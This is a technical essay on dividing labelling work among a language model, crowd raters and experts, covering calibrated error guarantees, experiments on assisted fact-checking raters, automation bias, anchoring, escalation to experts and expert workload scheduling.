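For example, suppose raters labelling everything would have an error rate slightly above 2%, the model's would be very slightly higher, and their errors are unrelated. If each option has a 5% chance of passing a 2% limit by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, nearly twice what the guarantee allows. Pairs that divide the work between raters and the model add further chances of a lucky pass. In practice, neighbouring pairs share most of their errors, which probably keeps the excess small, but the proof doesn't establish the stated 95%.

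A team can fix this with fixed-sequence testing. Before looking at the calibration labels, it writes down an order of threshold pairs, starting with the pair that sends every item to experts. Each later pair moves some items from experts to the model or to raters, but never between the model and raters. Because expert labels count as correct, each step can only add errors. The team tests the pairs in that order and stops at the first one that fails. The guarantee holds whether or not the raters are more accurate than the model.

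In the worked example, the model would take the easy sentences first and make about 8 errors per 1,000 sampled sentences. The 2% limit and the bell-curve margin allow five more errors. Raters are wrong on 10% of medium sentences, so they could take about 50 of the 150 medium sentences in the sample, or a third. Experts would label the rest. The team also needs raters' answers on the sampled medium sentences, which would cost about $75.

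The alternative is to test every pair and correct for the number of tests. With ten possible values for each threshold there are 55 pairs, so each test can have at most a 0.09% chance of a lucky pass. The exact bound then allows 7 errors in 1,000 instead of 12, which is too few for the model to keep all the easy sentences.

Recent theory offers other ways to handle error rates that don't move in one direction, but these control the average error over many calibration sets, not the chance that a particular set leads to too high an error. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that the error can exceed its limit by an amount on the order of √(log(m) / n), for m candidate settings and n calibration items. With 55 pairs and 1,000 items, this is about 6% before any constant factor, so the result is little help with a 2% limit. *Conformal Risk Control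 for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the standard proof needs only stability, which roughly means that one more calibration item would hardly change the result. A procedure can be stable even when the error rises and falls.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves an exact binomial guarantee for two thresholds in a related setting. The method sends items the judge model is uncertain about to a second evaluation mode before abstaining, and the guarantee covers the verdicts it accepts. The observed error was within the target in every configuration tested.

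### What an average guarantee allows

Confidently wrong labels use up the permitted errors and send more items to experts, but the guarantees still hold. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 sentences have wrong labels with scores above 0.99. About ten of them will be in the sample, where they count as errors even at very strict thresholds. The bell-curve margin allows 13 errors, so the threshold can let through only three more, and experts receive many sentences that the model labelled correctly. The experts correct the ten sampled errors, but the other 90 or so stay in the finished collection because their scores are too high for them to be sent to experts.

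Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case with two groups of items. The model is confident but always wrong on the first group, and unsure but always right on the second. Unless the error limit is very loose or the second group is very small, experts end up labelling all of the second group, where they have nothing to correct.

The limit is also an average, so the errors can all fall in one group of items. A 2% limit allows 200 errors among 10,000 sentences. If 200 of the sentences are about drug doses, all of them could be wrong. Huang and colleagues found a milder case on the test of knowledge, where the overall error met the target but the error on machine-learning questions exceeded it. Calibrating each subject separately fixed the problem, but this requires enough calibration items in every group. A 2% limit on kept items with 95% confidence requires at least 149 kept items per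 group.

Expert mistakes are outside the guarantee too. In the worked example, experts are wrong on 1.5% of all items, so a collection that meets the 2% limit could contain up to 3.5% errors. Where experts disagree, the bound applies only to agreement with whichever expert labelled the sample. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates this disagreement, which extra labels can't reduce, from the judge model's ignorance, which they can. Lail proposes sending experts the items with the most estimated ignorance. On a dataset of real human disagreement, this removed 83% more error than choosing items by total uncertainty, but choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked equally well.

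Finally, the guarantee covers only items like those in the sample. Candès and colleagues meet this condition by sampling from the same collection they label, but the guarantee does not extend to a threshold reused on next month's items.

Results are mixed when the test items differ from the calibration items. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, and still met their targets in more than 90% of runs. Zeng and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both calibrated on ordinary photographs and tested on artificially brightened ones. The overall error of Zeng and colleagues' method, HyPAC, stayed between 4.1% and 4.5% with a 5% limit, but its savings fell from 41% under the mildest brightening to 21% under the strongest. Huang and colleagues' error among kept labels rose to nearly 12% with a 10% limit.

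The two results are compatible. The brightened photographs made the models less confident, so HyPAC sent more of them to people, whose labels count as correct and lower the overall error. A change that made the model wrong but left its confidence high would be more dangerous, because no extra items would go to people. A team that keeps receiving items therefore needs new random samples from time to time, including items with high model confidence.

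## What assisted raters add on uncertain items

The guarantees in the previous section assume that every human label is correct, but raters are often wrong on items where a model is uncertain. Two large fact-checking experiments measured how much raters add on these items, with and without AI help. The help was the evidence a model had found in one experiment and the model's probability in the other.

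### Crowd workers at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues took their 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. To check the sentences, they trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks written by people. They sampled the model 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted answers, and took a vote among the remaining 33 or so.

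In the first round, 475 crowd workers rated the sentences without help from the model, and each sentence got five or six ratings. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the model. A majority vote of the raters was also less accurate than the model. (The paper gives 80.6% for the vote in one place and 84.7% in another.)

On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or less, the raters did better than the model:

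| Who labels the uncertain sentences | Accuracy on those 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Unassisted raters, majority vote | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| Raters with search results and evidence, majority vote | 84.5% | 91.3% |

Sending the uncertain sentences to unassisted raters corrected about 30 labels on balance, and giving raters the evidence corrected about 37 more. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they tested it on, which slightly inflates these results. However, routing with a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the model alone.

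Much of the accuracy in the last row comes from combining several ratings per item. Single ratings with evidence were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and the majority vote raised this to 84.5%. A team that pays for only one rating per item shouldn't expect the accuracy shown in the table.

### Why evidence helped more than verdicts

The choice of evidence was based on a second round, which compared ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the model's output, which consisted of search results, selected quotations ("evidence"), reasoning about each claim, a verdict and a confidence score. One group saw a "debate" made up of two outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it was inaccurate.

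This table gives the accuracy of single ratings on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

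Showing raters search results with selected quotations as evidence was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Search results without the quotations made almost no difference (68.7% accuracy), and the debate seemed to make raters slightly less accurate (64.9%), though that could be chance. Raters may have ignored the debate, which was twice as long as any other kind of help.

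Raters can adopt a model's verdict without checking anything. Seeing the model's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy by about 15 percentage points where the model was right and lowered it by about 16 points where it was wrong. The interface warned raters in several places that the output could be misleading, but this didn't prevent the drop in accuracy. Because the model was wrong on four in ten of these sentences, most of the gain disappeared.

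A quotation can be useful even if the model draws the wrong conclusion from it. For example, a model might find a page explaining that phosphorus feeds algae but be unable to tell which elements the earlier sentence about algae refers to. A rater who has read the whole answer can make that connection and use the page, but may just accept the verdict "inaccurate" if shown it.

When the model was wrong, showing raters its verdict significantly reduced their accuracy if the verdict came with a confidence score or with the reasoning and evidence behind it, but not if it appeared alone. Perhaps this was because the added information made the verdict more persuasive.

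The figures in the table also suggest that showing raters the model's verdict is seldom useful when routing items. If raters' accuracy in the last two columns stays the same on other groups of items, showing the verdict and reasoning works better than showing evidence alone only when the model is right on more than 74% of the items in a group. Above 76%, the model is more accurate than raters with either kind of help, so there is no reason to ask them. Jain and colleagues tried giving raters different help at different levels of confidence, and it brought no improvement.

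Paying raters for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. With the bonus, unassisted raters did better on sentences the model got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict were misled as often as without the bonus.

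### Practice removed the benefit

The benefit of evidence disappeared in a third round, with about 470 raters per group. By then, many people in the pool had practised on this and similar tasks. Without help, individual ratings of the 280 uncertain sentences were correct 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% in the second round and about as accurate as less practised raters had been with evidence.

Evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and seeing the model's full output, including its confidence, reduced it to 70.0%. With a majority vote on the uncertain sentences and the model's labels on the rest, accuracy on the whole collection was:

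- 90.3% with unassisted raters
- 90.5% with raters who saw search results and evidence
- 88.9% with raters who saw the full output

One plausible explanation is that practised raters had learned to find good evidence themselves, so the model's search saved them little work. Relying on the model's verdict may also have hurt their accuracy more, because their own judgement had improved while the model had stayed the same.

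The headline figure of 91.3% is hard to interpret because the raters who produced it could have taken part in earlier rounds, while the unassisted raters who produced the 89.3% were from the first round. Some of the difference is therefore probably due to practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The third round is a fairer comparison because all its groups worked at about the same time. In that round, evidence added only 0.2 points, or about four sentences. Routing to unassisted raters added 2.6 points over the model alone.

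A team with new or frequently changing raters still has good reason to show them evidence. A team with stable raters should repeat the comparison from time to time, because help that works in the first month may be useless or harmful later. Every kind of help also made raters slower.

### A probability instead of evidence

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) gave people only a number, GPT-4o's probability that a statement was true. They got this number by calibrating the model's token probabilities for "true" and "false". The model had no internet access. The statements came from a public database built from Wikipedia, and 65% of them were true.

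The method depends on a function V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after learning that the model's probability is x. Researchers can measure V(x) directly. They don't need to know whether people trust the model, ignore it or stop trying, because V(x) already includes the effects of these reactions.

The model's own chance of being right is max(x, 1 − x), since it answers "true" if x is above 0.5 and "false" if x is below. The rule for routing is then:

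keep the model's label when max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

To estimate V(x), Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of a $20 prize that rose with their accuracy. Some points on the resulting curve are:

| Model's probability of "true" | Person who sees it is right | Model is right |
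|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% |
| 0.50 | 62% | 50% |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% |

The model beat people when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, so the best policy was to keep its label in those ranges. People then judged the remaining 45% of statements.

The estimated V(x) curve bends upwards, which means that showing people a precise probability is at least as good as showing them a vague one. For example, telling people 0.4 for some statements and 0.6 for others gives average accuracy at least as high as telling them 0.5 for all. But the curve is nearly flat between 0.33 and 0.69, so the extra precision should improve accuracy very little there.

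### Testing five policies

Agarwal and colleagues then tested these predictions in a second experiment. Each participant judged 40 new statements, eight under each of five policies, for a total of 80,000 judgements. "Routing" in the table means that the model's label is final for items outside the uncertain range. The Stoplight policy replaces the exact probability with one of three values.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
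|---|---|---|
| Routing, people see the probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Routing, people don't see it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People judge everything and see the probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge everything with Stoplight | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People judge everything without help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The model alone was right 73.3% of the time. Routing raised accuracy by 1.6 points, and only 0.2 points of that gain came from showing people the probability, a difference that could easily be chance. Showing the probability helped much more when people judged every item, adding 3.5 points, but they were still slightly less accurate than the model alone.

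The predictions were close enough to be useful. The largest error was 1.6 points, for the policy without help or routing. V(x) assumes that people find a statement equally hard whether or not the model is confident about it, but they did somewhat better on statements where the model was confident, even though they couldn't see the model's probability.

The experiment also tested the common worry that people stop trying when a model gives them an answer. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model was certain than when its probability was 0.5. On average across all statements, seeing the model's probability reduced measures of effort by roughly a tenth. But on statements with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, seeing it saved only about one second, and people's own information was no less accurate. Routing therefore removes most of the items on which people would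 put in less effort.

When people judged every statement, their main mistake was giving too much weight to their own information. Correcting this would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the model would have added only 0.1. Routing already captures most of this improvement because people no longer judge the statements the model is confident about. A statistical rule that optimally combined each person's stated probability with the model's was right 75.3% of the time, only slightly more than the 74.9% from routing. So on this task, training raters to weigh the model's probability correctly would add little beyond routing.

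### What is left for raters when the model improves

GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024. Because V(x) describes people and not a particular model, Agarwal and colleagues could combine it with newer models' probabilities to estimate how routing would perform. They did this with 5,000 of the statements:

| Model | Model alone | With routing | Share sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
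| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.4% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, people would still judge about one statement in seven, but accuracy would barely improve. Most of those statements are near the edge of the uncertain range, where people are barely more accurate than the model. Avoiding one error would take about 35 human labels, compared with about 20 with GPT-4o. Having people judge every statement would reduce accuracy to 83.0%, even if they could see the model's probability.

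These are calculations, because nobody showed Sol's probabilities to people. They assume that people would do as well on Sol's low-confidence statements as they did on GPT-4o's. That is probably too optimistic, because a stronger model resolves the easier cases and leaves people with the harder ones. Some of the remaining errors may not be real, since Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous reference labels.

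The estimate suggests that teams should compare the model with the raters again whenever they replace the model, and be prepared to drop the raters. A different kind of help, such as evidence, might still produce a larger gain.

### Comparing evidence with a probability

In both experiments, routing some items to people without AI help beat using the model alone. The gains were similar, 1.6 points at DeepMind and 1.4 in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, although people judged 15% of the items in one and around 45% in the other. DeepMind also used several ratings per item, while Agarwal and colleagues used one.

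The experiments differ on the value of assistance. Evidence raised the accuracy of less practised raters on uncertain items by 6 points, whereas the model's probability added almost nothing. This makes sense, because a probability near 0.5 carries very little information about whether a statement is true, while the pages the model found might still help. DeepMind's second round supports this explanation, since raters who saw evidence did significantly better than those who saw only the verdict and confidence score.

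The two papers also seem to disagree about whether people follow AI too much or too little. Jain and colleagues report over-reliance, which they define as doing worse than unassisted raters on items the model gets wrong. Agarwal and colleagues report that people under-respond to the model, since they would have been more accurate if they had copied its confident answers.

Both can be true, partly because the definitions differ. Even a rater who gave the model's verdict the right weight would do worse on items where it was wrong, because anyone who uses an imperfect source will sometimes follow its mistakes. The relevant measure for a router is the net effect on the items raters receive. By that measure, the full output at DeepMind was of little use to new raters and harmful to practised ones.

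Neither experiment had a further tier of trained experts. Even in DeepMind's most accurate setup, the majority vote was wrong on about 43 of the 280 uncertain sentences.

### Telling people that the model deferred

Routers usually rely on accuracy figures from people labelling alone, but people may behave differently when they know that a model has passed them an item. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They asked people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal, which might be a speck on the horizon.

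The 198 participants each saw 80 pictures that a model had deferred. For each picture, they learned that the model had deferred, saw its prediction, got both messages, or got neither. Accuracy was 58.4% with neither message and 61.9% when they learned only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult picture.

Seeing the model's prediction lowered people's accuracy overall. The researchers had chosen the pictures so that the model was right on exactly half. A right prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points, while a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Right predictions helped less because people already tended to agree with them. On the pictures the model got wrong, people were close to guessing and so were easier to sway. They also followed the prediction more often when they were unsure of their own answer, as raters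 will often be with the items a router sends them.

These participants saw pictures with and without the deferral message in the same session. In a working system, raters may receive only deferred items. In that case the message wouldn't distinguish difficult items from easy ones, and it isn't known whether the message would still make people concentrate.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found a less welcome effect among hospital clinicians. In the study, 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute breathing failure, who were described in written cases. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the model made a separate prediction for each condition. For some clinicians, the system hid the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed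 "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the conditions with hidden predictions, or the equivalent conditions for the other groups.

| What clinicians saw | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Message that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring was better than showing a wrong prediction, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They also rated the cases as slightly harder. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians read the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the hidden ones. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments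 rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had.

The same risk could arise in text annotation when an item needs several labels and the router defers only some of them. A rater who sees the model's suggestions for three themes and a blank for the fourth may conclude that the fourth is absent. Hiding all the suggestions until the rater has finished would avoid this.

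### When most deferred items have the same answer

A router can also affect raters through the mix of items it sends them. Models tend to be less sure about categories that were rare in their training data, so those categories can be overrepresented in the human queue. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three routers on chest X-rays, with a rare class that made up about 3% of the training images. When the routers deferred 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those in the rare class.

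The researchers then had 226 people sort 150 photographs of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Some people got an even mix, and for others 90% of the pictures were of one kind. People were right 75% of the time in the even mix and about 65% of the time in each uneven mix. In the uneven mixes, they did worse on the common kind than people did in the even mix. For example, people recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies in the even mix, but 62% when 90% of the galaxies were smooth.

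Studies of airport security screening have found the opposite error, in which people miss things because they are rare. Pesenti and colleagues think their participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. In the uneven groups, the longer the run before someone changed their answer, the more likely the change was to be wrong. This analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is tentative.

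A simple precaution is to tell raters what mix of items to expect. In the version of routing that hid the model's probability, Agarwal and colleagues told raters that 57% of the statements they would judge were true. Pesenti and colleagues recommend something similar but haven't tested whether it works.

### Anchoring on the model's labels

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It is a particular problem when a task has several defensible answers, because a plausible suggestion gives a rater little reason to look for another. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied anchoring with 410 crowd workers, who marked themes such as vaccine hesitancy or street violence in quotations from community discussions. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

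Some workers had no help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The suggestions appeared as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted. Workers readily adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed how often each theme appeared in the final labels. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how helpful they found them.

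When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as reference labels, the models' measured performance rose significantly, although the models' answers were the same. This can be worse for a router than an ordinary labelling error. If a model is wrong on 20% of a calibration set and the people checking it accept half of those wrong labels, its measured error will be 10%, and every threshold chosen from that sample will be too lenient. People who label a calibration set should therefore not see the model's labels first.

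Raters can still benefit from the model's answer if they see it later. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels texts in several languages by attributes of the speaker, annotators judge each text before seeing the model's output, and an expert then reviews the disagreements. In several cases the model caught something the annotators had missed, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. Having annotators judge first preserves an independent human label for measuring the model, and the disagreements show which items need a second look.

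## Passing the hardest items to experts

Some items are too hard for both the model and the assisted raters. The router may not flag them in advance, because its only inputs are the item and the model's output. A rater's answer adds evidence about which items need an expert.

The cost-minimising rule covers this second hand-off too. An expert is worth paying for when

(chance that the rater's label is wrong − chance that the expert is wrong) × cost of an error > price of an expert label

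In the worked example, an expert costs $10 and an error costs $40, so escalating an item is worth the money only if the gap between the two chances is more than 25 percentage points. A good escalation signal identifies items with a gap that large.

### When a split vote justifies an expert

The most direct signal is disagreement among raters. Suppose three raters label each of the 2,000 medium and hard sentences in the worked example and make mistakes independently.

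| Sentences and vote | Number | Majority wrong | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, unanimous | 1,095 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Medium, split | 405 | 10% | 3% |
| Hard, unanimous | 140 | 23% | 5% |
| Hard, split | 360 | 40% | 5% |

The majority's error rate exceeds the expert's by more than 25 points only on hard sentences with a split vote. On a yes-or-no question, a two-to-one majority is no more reliable than a single rater, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave one. If the team can't tell medium sentences from hard ones, the majority is wrong on 24% of all split votes and an expert on 4%, so calling the expert is worth the money only if an error costs more than about $50.

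The next table compares whole policies for the 2,000 sentences.

| Who labels them | Cost of labels | Errors | Labels plus errors at $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | $1,000 | 350 | $15,000 |
| Three raters, majority vote | $3,000 | 218 | $11,700 |
| Two raters, expert if they disagree | $7,100 | 115 | $11,700 |
| Three raters, expert if they split | $10,650 | 64 | $13,200 |
| Expert alone | $20,000 | 70 | $22,800 |

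Having three raters label each item and sending split votes to an expert produces slightly fewer errors than using experts alone, at about half the price. This policy becomes the cheapest overall once an error costs more than about $69.

Real raters do worse than this because they tend to make mistakes on the same items. In the first round at DeepMind, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time if mistakes had been independent, but Jain and colleagues report figures no higher than 85%. More unanimous votes will therefore be wrong than the table shows, and a rule based on split votes will miss them.

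The price of three raters also varies. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that three crowd workers' labels cost about £0.41 per item, which is close to what the example assumes for a single rater. But poor vetting can more than double the price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd labels nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples but $93.33 per 100 usable ones, because the researchers had to pay workers whose answers they discarded. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate than crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English.

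### A rater's own confidence

Asking raters how sure they are takes almost no effort, but their answers are a weak signal of whether they are right. In the first fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people estimated the probability that each statement was true. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true.

The study's overall figures imply that about 37% of "false" answers and 22% of "true" answers were wrong. Answers given with complete certainty were therefore wrong only 6 to 8 percentage points less often. Even the "definitely false" answers have an error rate 24 points higher than that of an expert who is wrong 5% of the time, which is almost enough to justify an expert at the example's prices. A team that escalated only the answers raters felt unsure about would miss the errors in the answers they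 felt sure about.

Raters can learn to judge more accurately how likely they are to be right. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that calibrating people's self-confidence made it match their correctness more closely. Calibration didn't significantly change how often they agreed with the AI, but when they disagreed with it, they more often followed whichever side was more confident.

A team can also correct raters' stated confidence afterwards, as it would a model's scores. If a rater's "certain" answers have been right 75% of the time on items with reference labels, the escalation rule should use 75%. This requires a record for each rater. Agarwal and colleagues found that people's accuracy varied predictably with their answers to comprehension questions, their effort and their results on the first few statements. Tailoring the routing to these differences hardly improved predicted accuracy,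 but their system had no experts to pass a weak rater's answers to.

### Time, disagreement with the model and item type

The time a rater takes to answer is hard to interpret. People in the same experiment answered faster when the model was certain and as they gained practice, so a quick answer may come from an easy item, a confident model, an experienced rater or a careless rater. Whether the rater consulted an outside source is probably more informative, because people's certainty was least reliable when they hadn't. Participants reported using an outside source for 64% of statements.

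Disagreement between the rater and the model is a better signal, provided the rater answers before seeing the model's verdict. We can estimate how much better from DeepMind's second-round results for unassisted raters. If every answer is counted as either "accurate" or "inaccurate", a single rater disagreed with the model on about 42% of the uncertain sentences. The rater was wrong on 42% of those and on 26% of the rest. If experts have a 5% error rate, using one would reduce errors by 37 percentage points on the disagreements and 21 on the rest, so at the example's prices only the disagreements are worth sending to an expert.

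The direction of the disagreement can matter too. In *WhoSaidIt*, the Duolingo project on speaker attributes, the original annotators were usually right when they marked an attribute, with precision above 90% for eight of the nine labels. But they often missed about half of the cases where an attribute applied. The sample contained extra disagreements between the model and the annotators, so the usual miss rate is probably lower. An expert on such a task should look first at texts where the model marks an attribute and the annotator doesn't.

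Some items can be identified as hard from their type, before any rater sees them. When *WhoSaidIt* annotators relabelled texts under clearer guidelines, the stability of the old labels depended heavily on the attribute and the language. For the label "female", Cohen's kappa was 1.00 in Japanese and 0.04 in English (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

If the team knows that a sentence is hard, it should send the sentence straight to an expert. In the worked example, asking three raters first and sending split votes to an expert has an expected cost of $12.70 per hard sentence, including the cost of errors. Skipping the raters lowers that to $12.00 and cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%.

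### Using expert answers on more than one item

Before language models, crowd workers were the usual cheap tier, and some methods used experts to check the workers instead of the hardest items. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi (2018), in *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison*, describe a family of such methods that they had developed since 2011. Experts label a small random sample, and crowd workers label everything. In the first version, each worker gets an ability score:

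ability = (right answers − wrong answers) / number of expert-labelled items

A worker who gets 18 of 20 right scores 0.8, and one who gets 10 right scores 0. The method provisionally labels the other items by a vote weighted by these scores. It then estimates each item's difficulty from the share of workers who agree with its provisional label, and takes a final vote that weighs both ability and difficulty. A later version reverses the votes of workers who are nearly always wrong, since their answers are informative too.

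One expert label can improve the weights on thousands of items this way. But if the good workers all misunderstand an item, the weighted vote will be wrong, so some items still need to be labeled by an expert.

Projects from 2026 mostly use models to choose items for experts. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), which concerns clinical trial documents, a language model adjudicates annotations from people and AI. Experts review the low-confidence adjudications, as well as a random sample of the data to check the adjudicating model. At Duolingo, a senior expert rules on selected disagreements between annotators and the model and also audits labels at random. The Duolingo paper doesn't report how often the expert overturned a label, so the value of that review is unknown.

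*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses expert answers to revise the codebook, the written instructions that models follow when they label. The method picks items on which several language models disagree and asks experts about those. The best version took a few hours of expert time and produced a codebook that outperformed one from months of expert annotation and revision. If many items are hard for the same reason, clarifying the instructions is likely to be a better use of an expert's time than labelling the items one by one.

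What experts see also affects their answers. To reduce anchoring, *Double Triangle Annotation* shows a human jury two conflicting outputs instead of a single suggestion to accept or reject. An expert who receives a disputed item could similarly see both labels without being told which came from the model.

### Limited expert hours

The rule above treats each item separately, so it can send an expert far more items than that person has time to label. Giving each item to its best available expert in turn isn't a good solution. Suppose two experts can take one item each, with these chances of being right:

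| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Item 2 | 90% | 60% |

If A takes item 1, B has to take item 2, and the average is 77.5%. Swapping them raises it to 90%.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, solve this problem for a whole batch, such as a day's cases. One model estimates the chance that each expert will be right on each item, and another does the same for an automatic label. A solver then looks for the assignment with the highest total of these estimates, within each expert's limit for that batch. The team can change the limits without retraining, for example to allow for holidays and part-time work. Training requires only one expert's answer per item.

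The researchers tested the method on simulated bank-account applications with nine simulated fraud analysts, and it lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. They mainly compared it with a method that assigns each item to the best expert, or to the next best when that person is full. The comparison method also differed in training a separate model for each expert, so better assignment may explain only part of the gain. In one of the six scenarios, the new method did no better than random assignment because its estimates of which expert would be right were unreliable.

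Alves and colleagues also warn against training the model to specialise in the items it will keep. If experts are unavailable, the model has to label items it never learned to handle. Another risk is that the best expert appears to perform badly because they receive the hardest cases. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every expert some random items, which makes comparisons fair and provides new training data.

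A simpler constraint limits only the total amount of human work. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, train a router to reach a target coverage. For each item, the router can use the model alone, a particular expert alone, or a combination of the model and a particular expert. Training adds a penalty whenever the average probability of choosing the model alone falls below the target:

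penalty = weight × (target coverage − average probability of model alone)²

The weight grows during training, so the router can't ignore the target for long.

The usual alternative is to train the router first, sort the test items by its deferral scores, and defer from the top until coverage reaches the target. Zhang and colleagues object that a system can't sort the items first if it must decide on each one as it arrives, though a team with a fixed collection can. Their other objection applies in both cases. Routers trained for 20% and 60% coverage had clearly different accuracy at the same coverage, so one router's accuracy curve doesn't show what a router trained for another target could achieve.

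Their method was more accurate than the alternatives at every coverage level on six image datasets, but it doesn't limit any one person's workload. On tissue images labelled by three pathologists, it did well by selecting the one who was 99% accurate, and that pathologist might not have time for all those images.

### What a queue does to the threshold

When experts are busy, labeling one item takes time from another, so the effective price of an expert's label rises above the fee. Suppose an error in the worked example costs $200. An expert's label is then worth $14 on a medium sentence with a split vote, $36 on a hard one with a unanimous vote, and $70 on a hard one with a split vote. At $10 each, the team would send all 905 of these sentences to experts. If the experts have time for only 360, the effective price must rise above $36 so that only the hard sentences with split votes go to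 experts.

The right threshold therefore changes with the workload. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study this for social media posts, where delay causes harm because people keep seeing a bad post while it waits for review. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month. Platforms typically use two fixed thresholds and send the posts that score between them to reviewers. The queue then overflows on busy days, while on quiet days reviewers could check more posts than they are sent.

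Lykouris and Weng replace the fixed thresholds with a rule that depends on the queue. Send a post for review if

weight × (expected harm per hour without review) × (hours people will see it) > number of similar posts waiting

For example, with a weight of 5 and an expected harm of 0.05 per hour, a post that people will see for 40 hours goes to review if fewer than ten similar posts are waiting. A post that people will see for only 4 hours goes to review only if none are waiting. The expected harm includes both leaving a harmful post up and removing a harmless one.

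The rule also changes which posts are worth reviewing. A post whose average predicted harm is near the borderline may belong to a type whose harm hardly varies, so reviewing it would gain little. Another type may look clearly harmless on average but include a few very harmful posts, and reviewing those could prevent more damage.

In simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that ignore the queue, but the theory assumes that reviewers always discover the true harm of a post. In a labelling project without urgent deadlines, waiting does less damage, so it may be enough to rank items by the expected benefit of an expert label and work down the list until the experts' available hours are used up.

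### When experts are wrong or disagree

Experts' accuracy differs widely even within one profession. The three pathologists in Zhang and colleagues' data were 88%, 91% and 99% accurate, and the three chest X-ray readers were about 80%, 89% and 94% accurate. On the split votes in the worked example, where the majority is wrong 24% of the time, an expert who is 99% accurate costs about $43 per error avoided, compared with about $240 for one who is 80% accurate.

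Asking two experts to label the same sample independently gives a rough check on their accuracy. On yes-or-no items, two experts who are each right 95% of the time and make independent mistakes agree on about 90% of items. If each is right 80% of the time, they agree on 68%. The sample should come from the items that raters pass on, since experts may agree much more often on ordinary ones.

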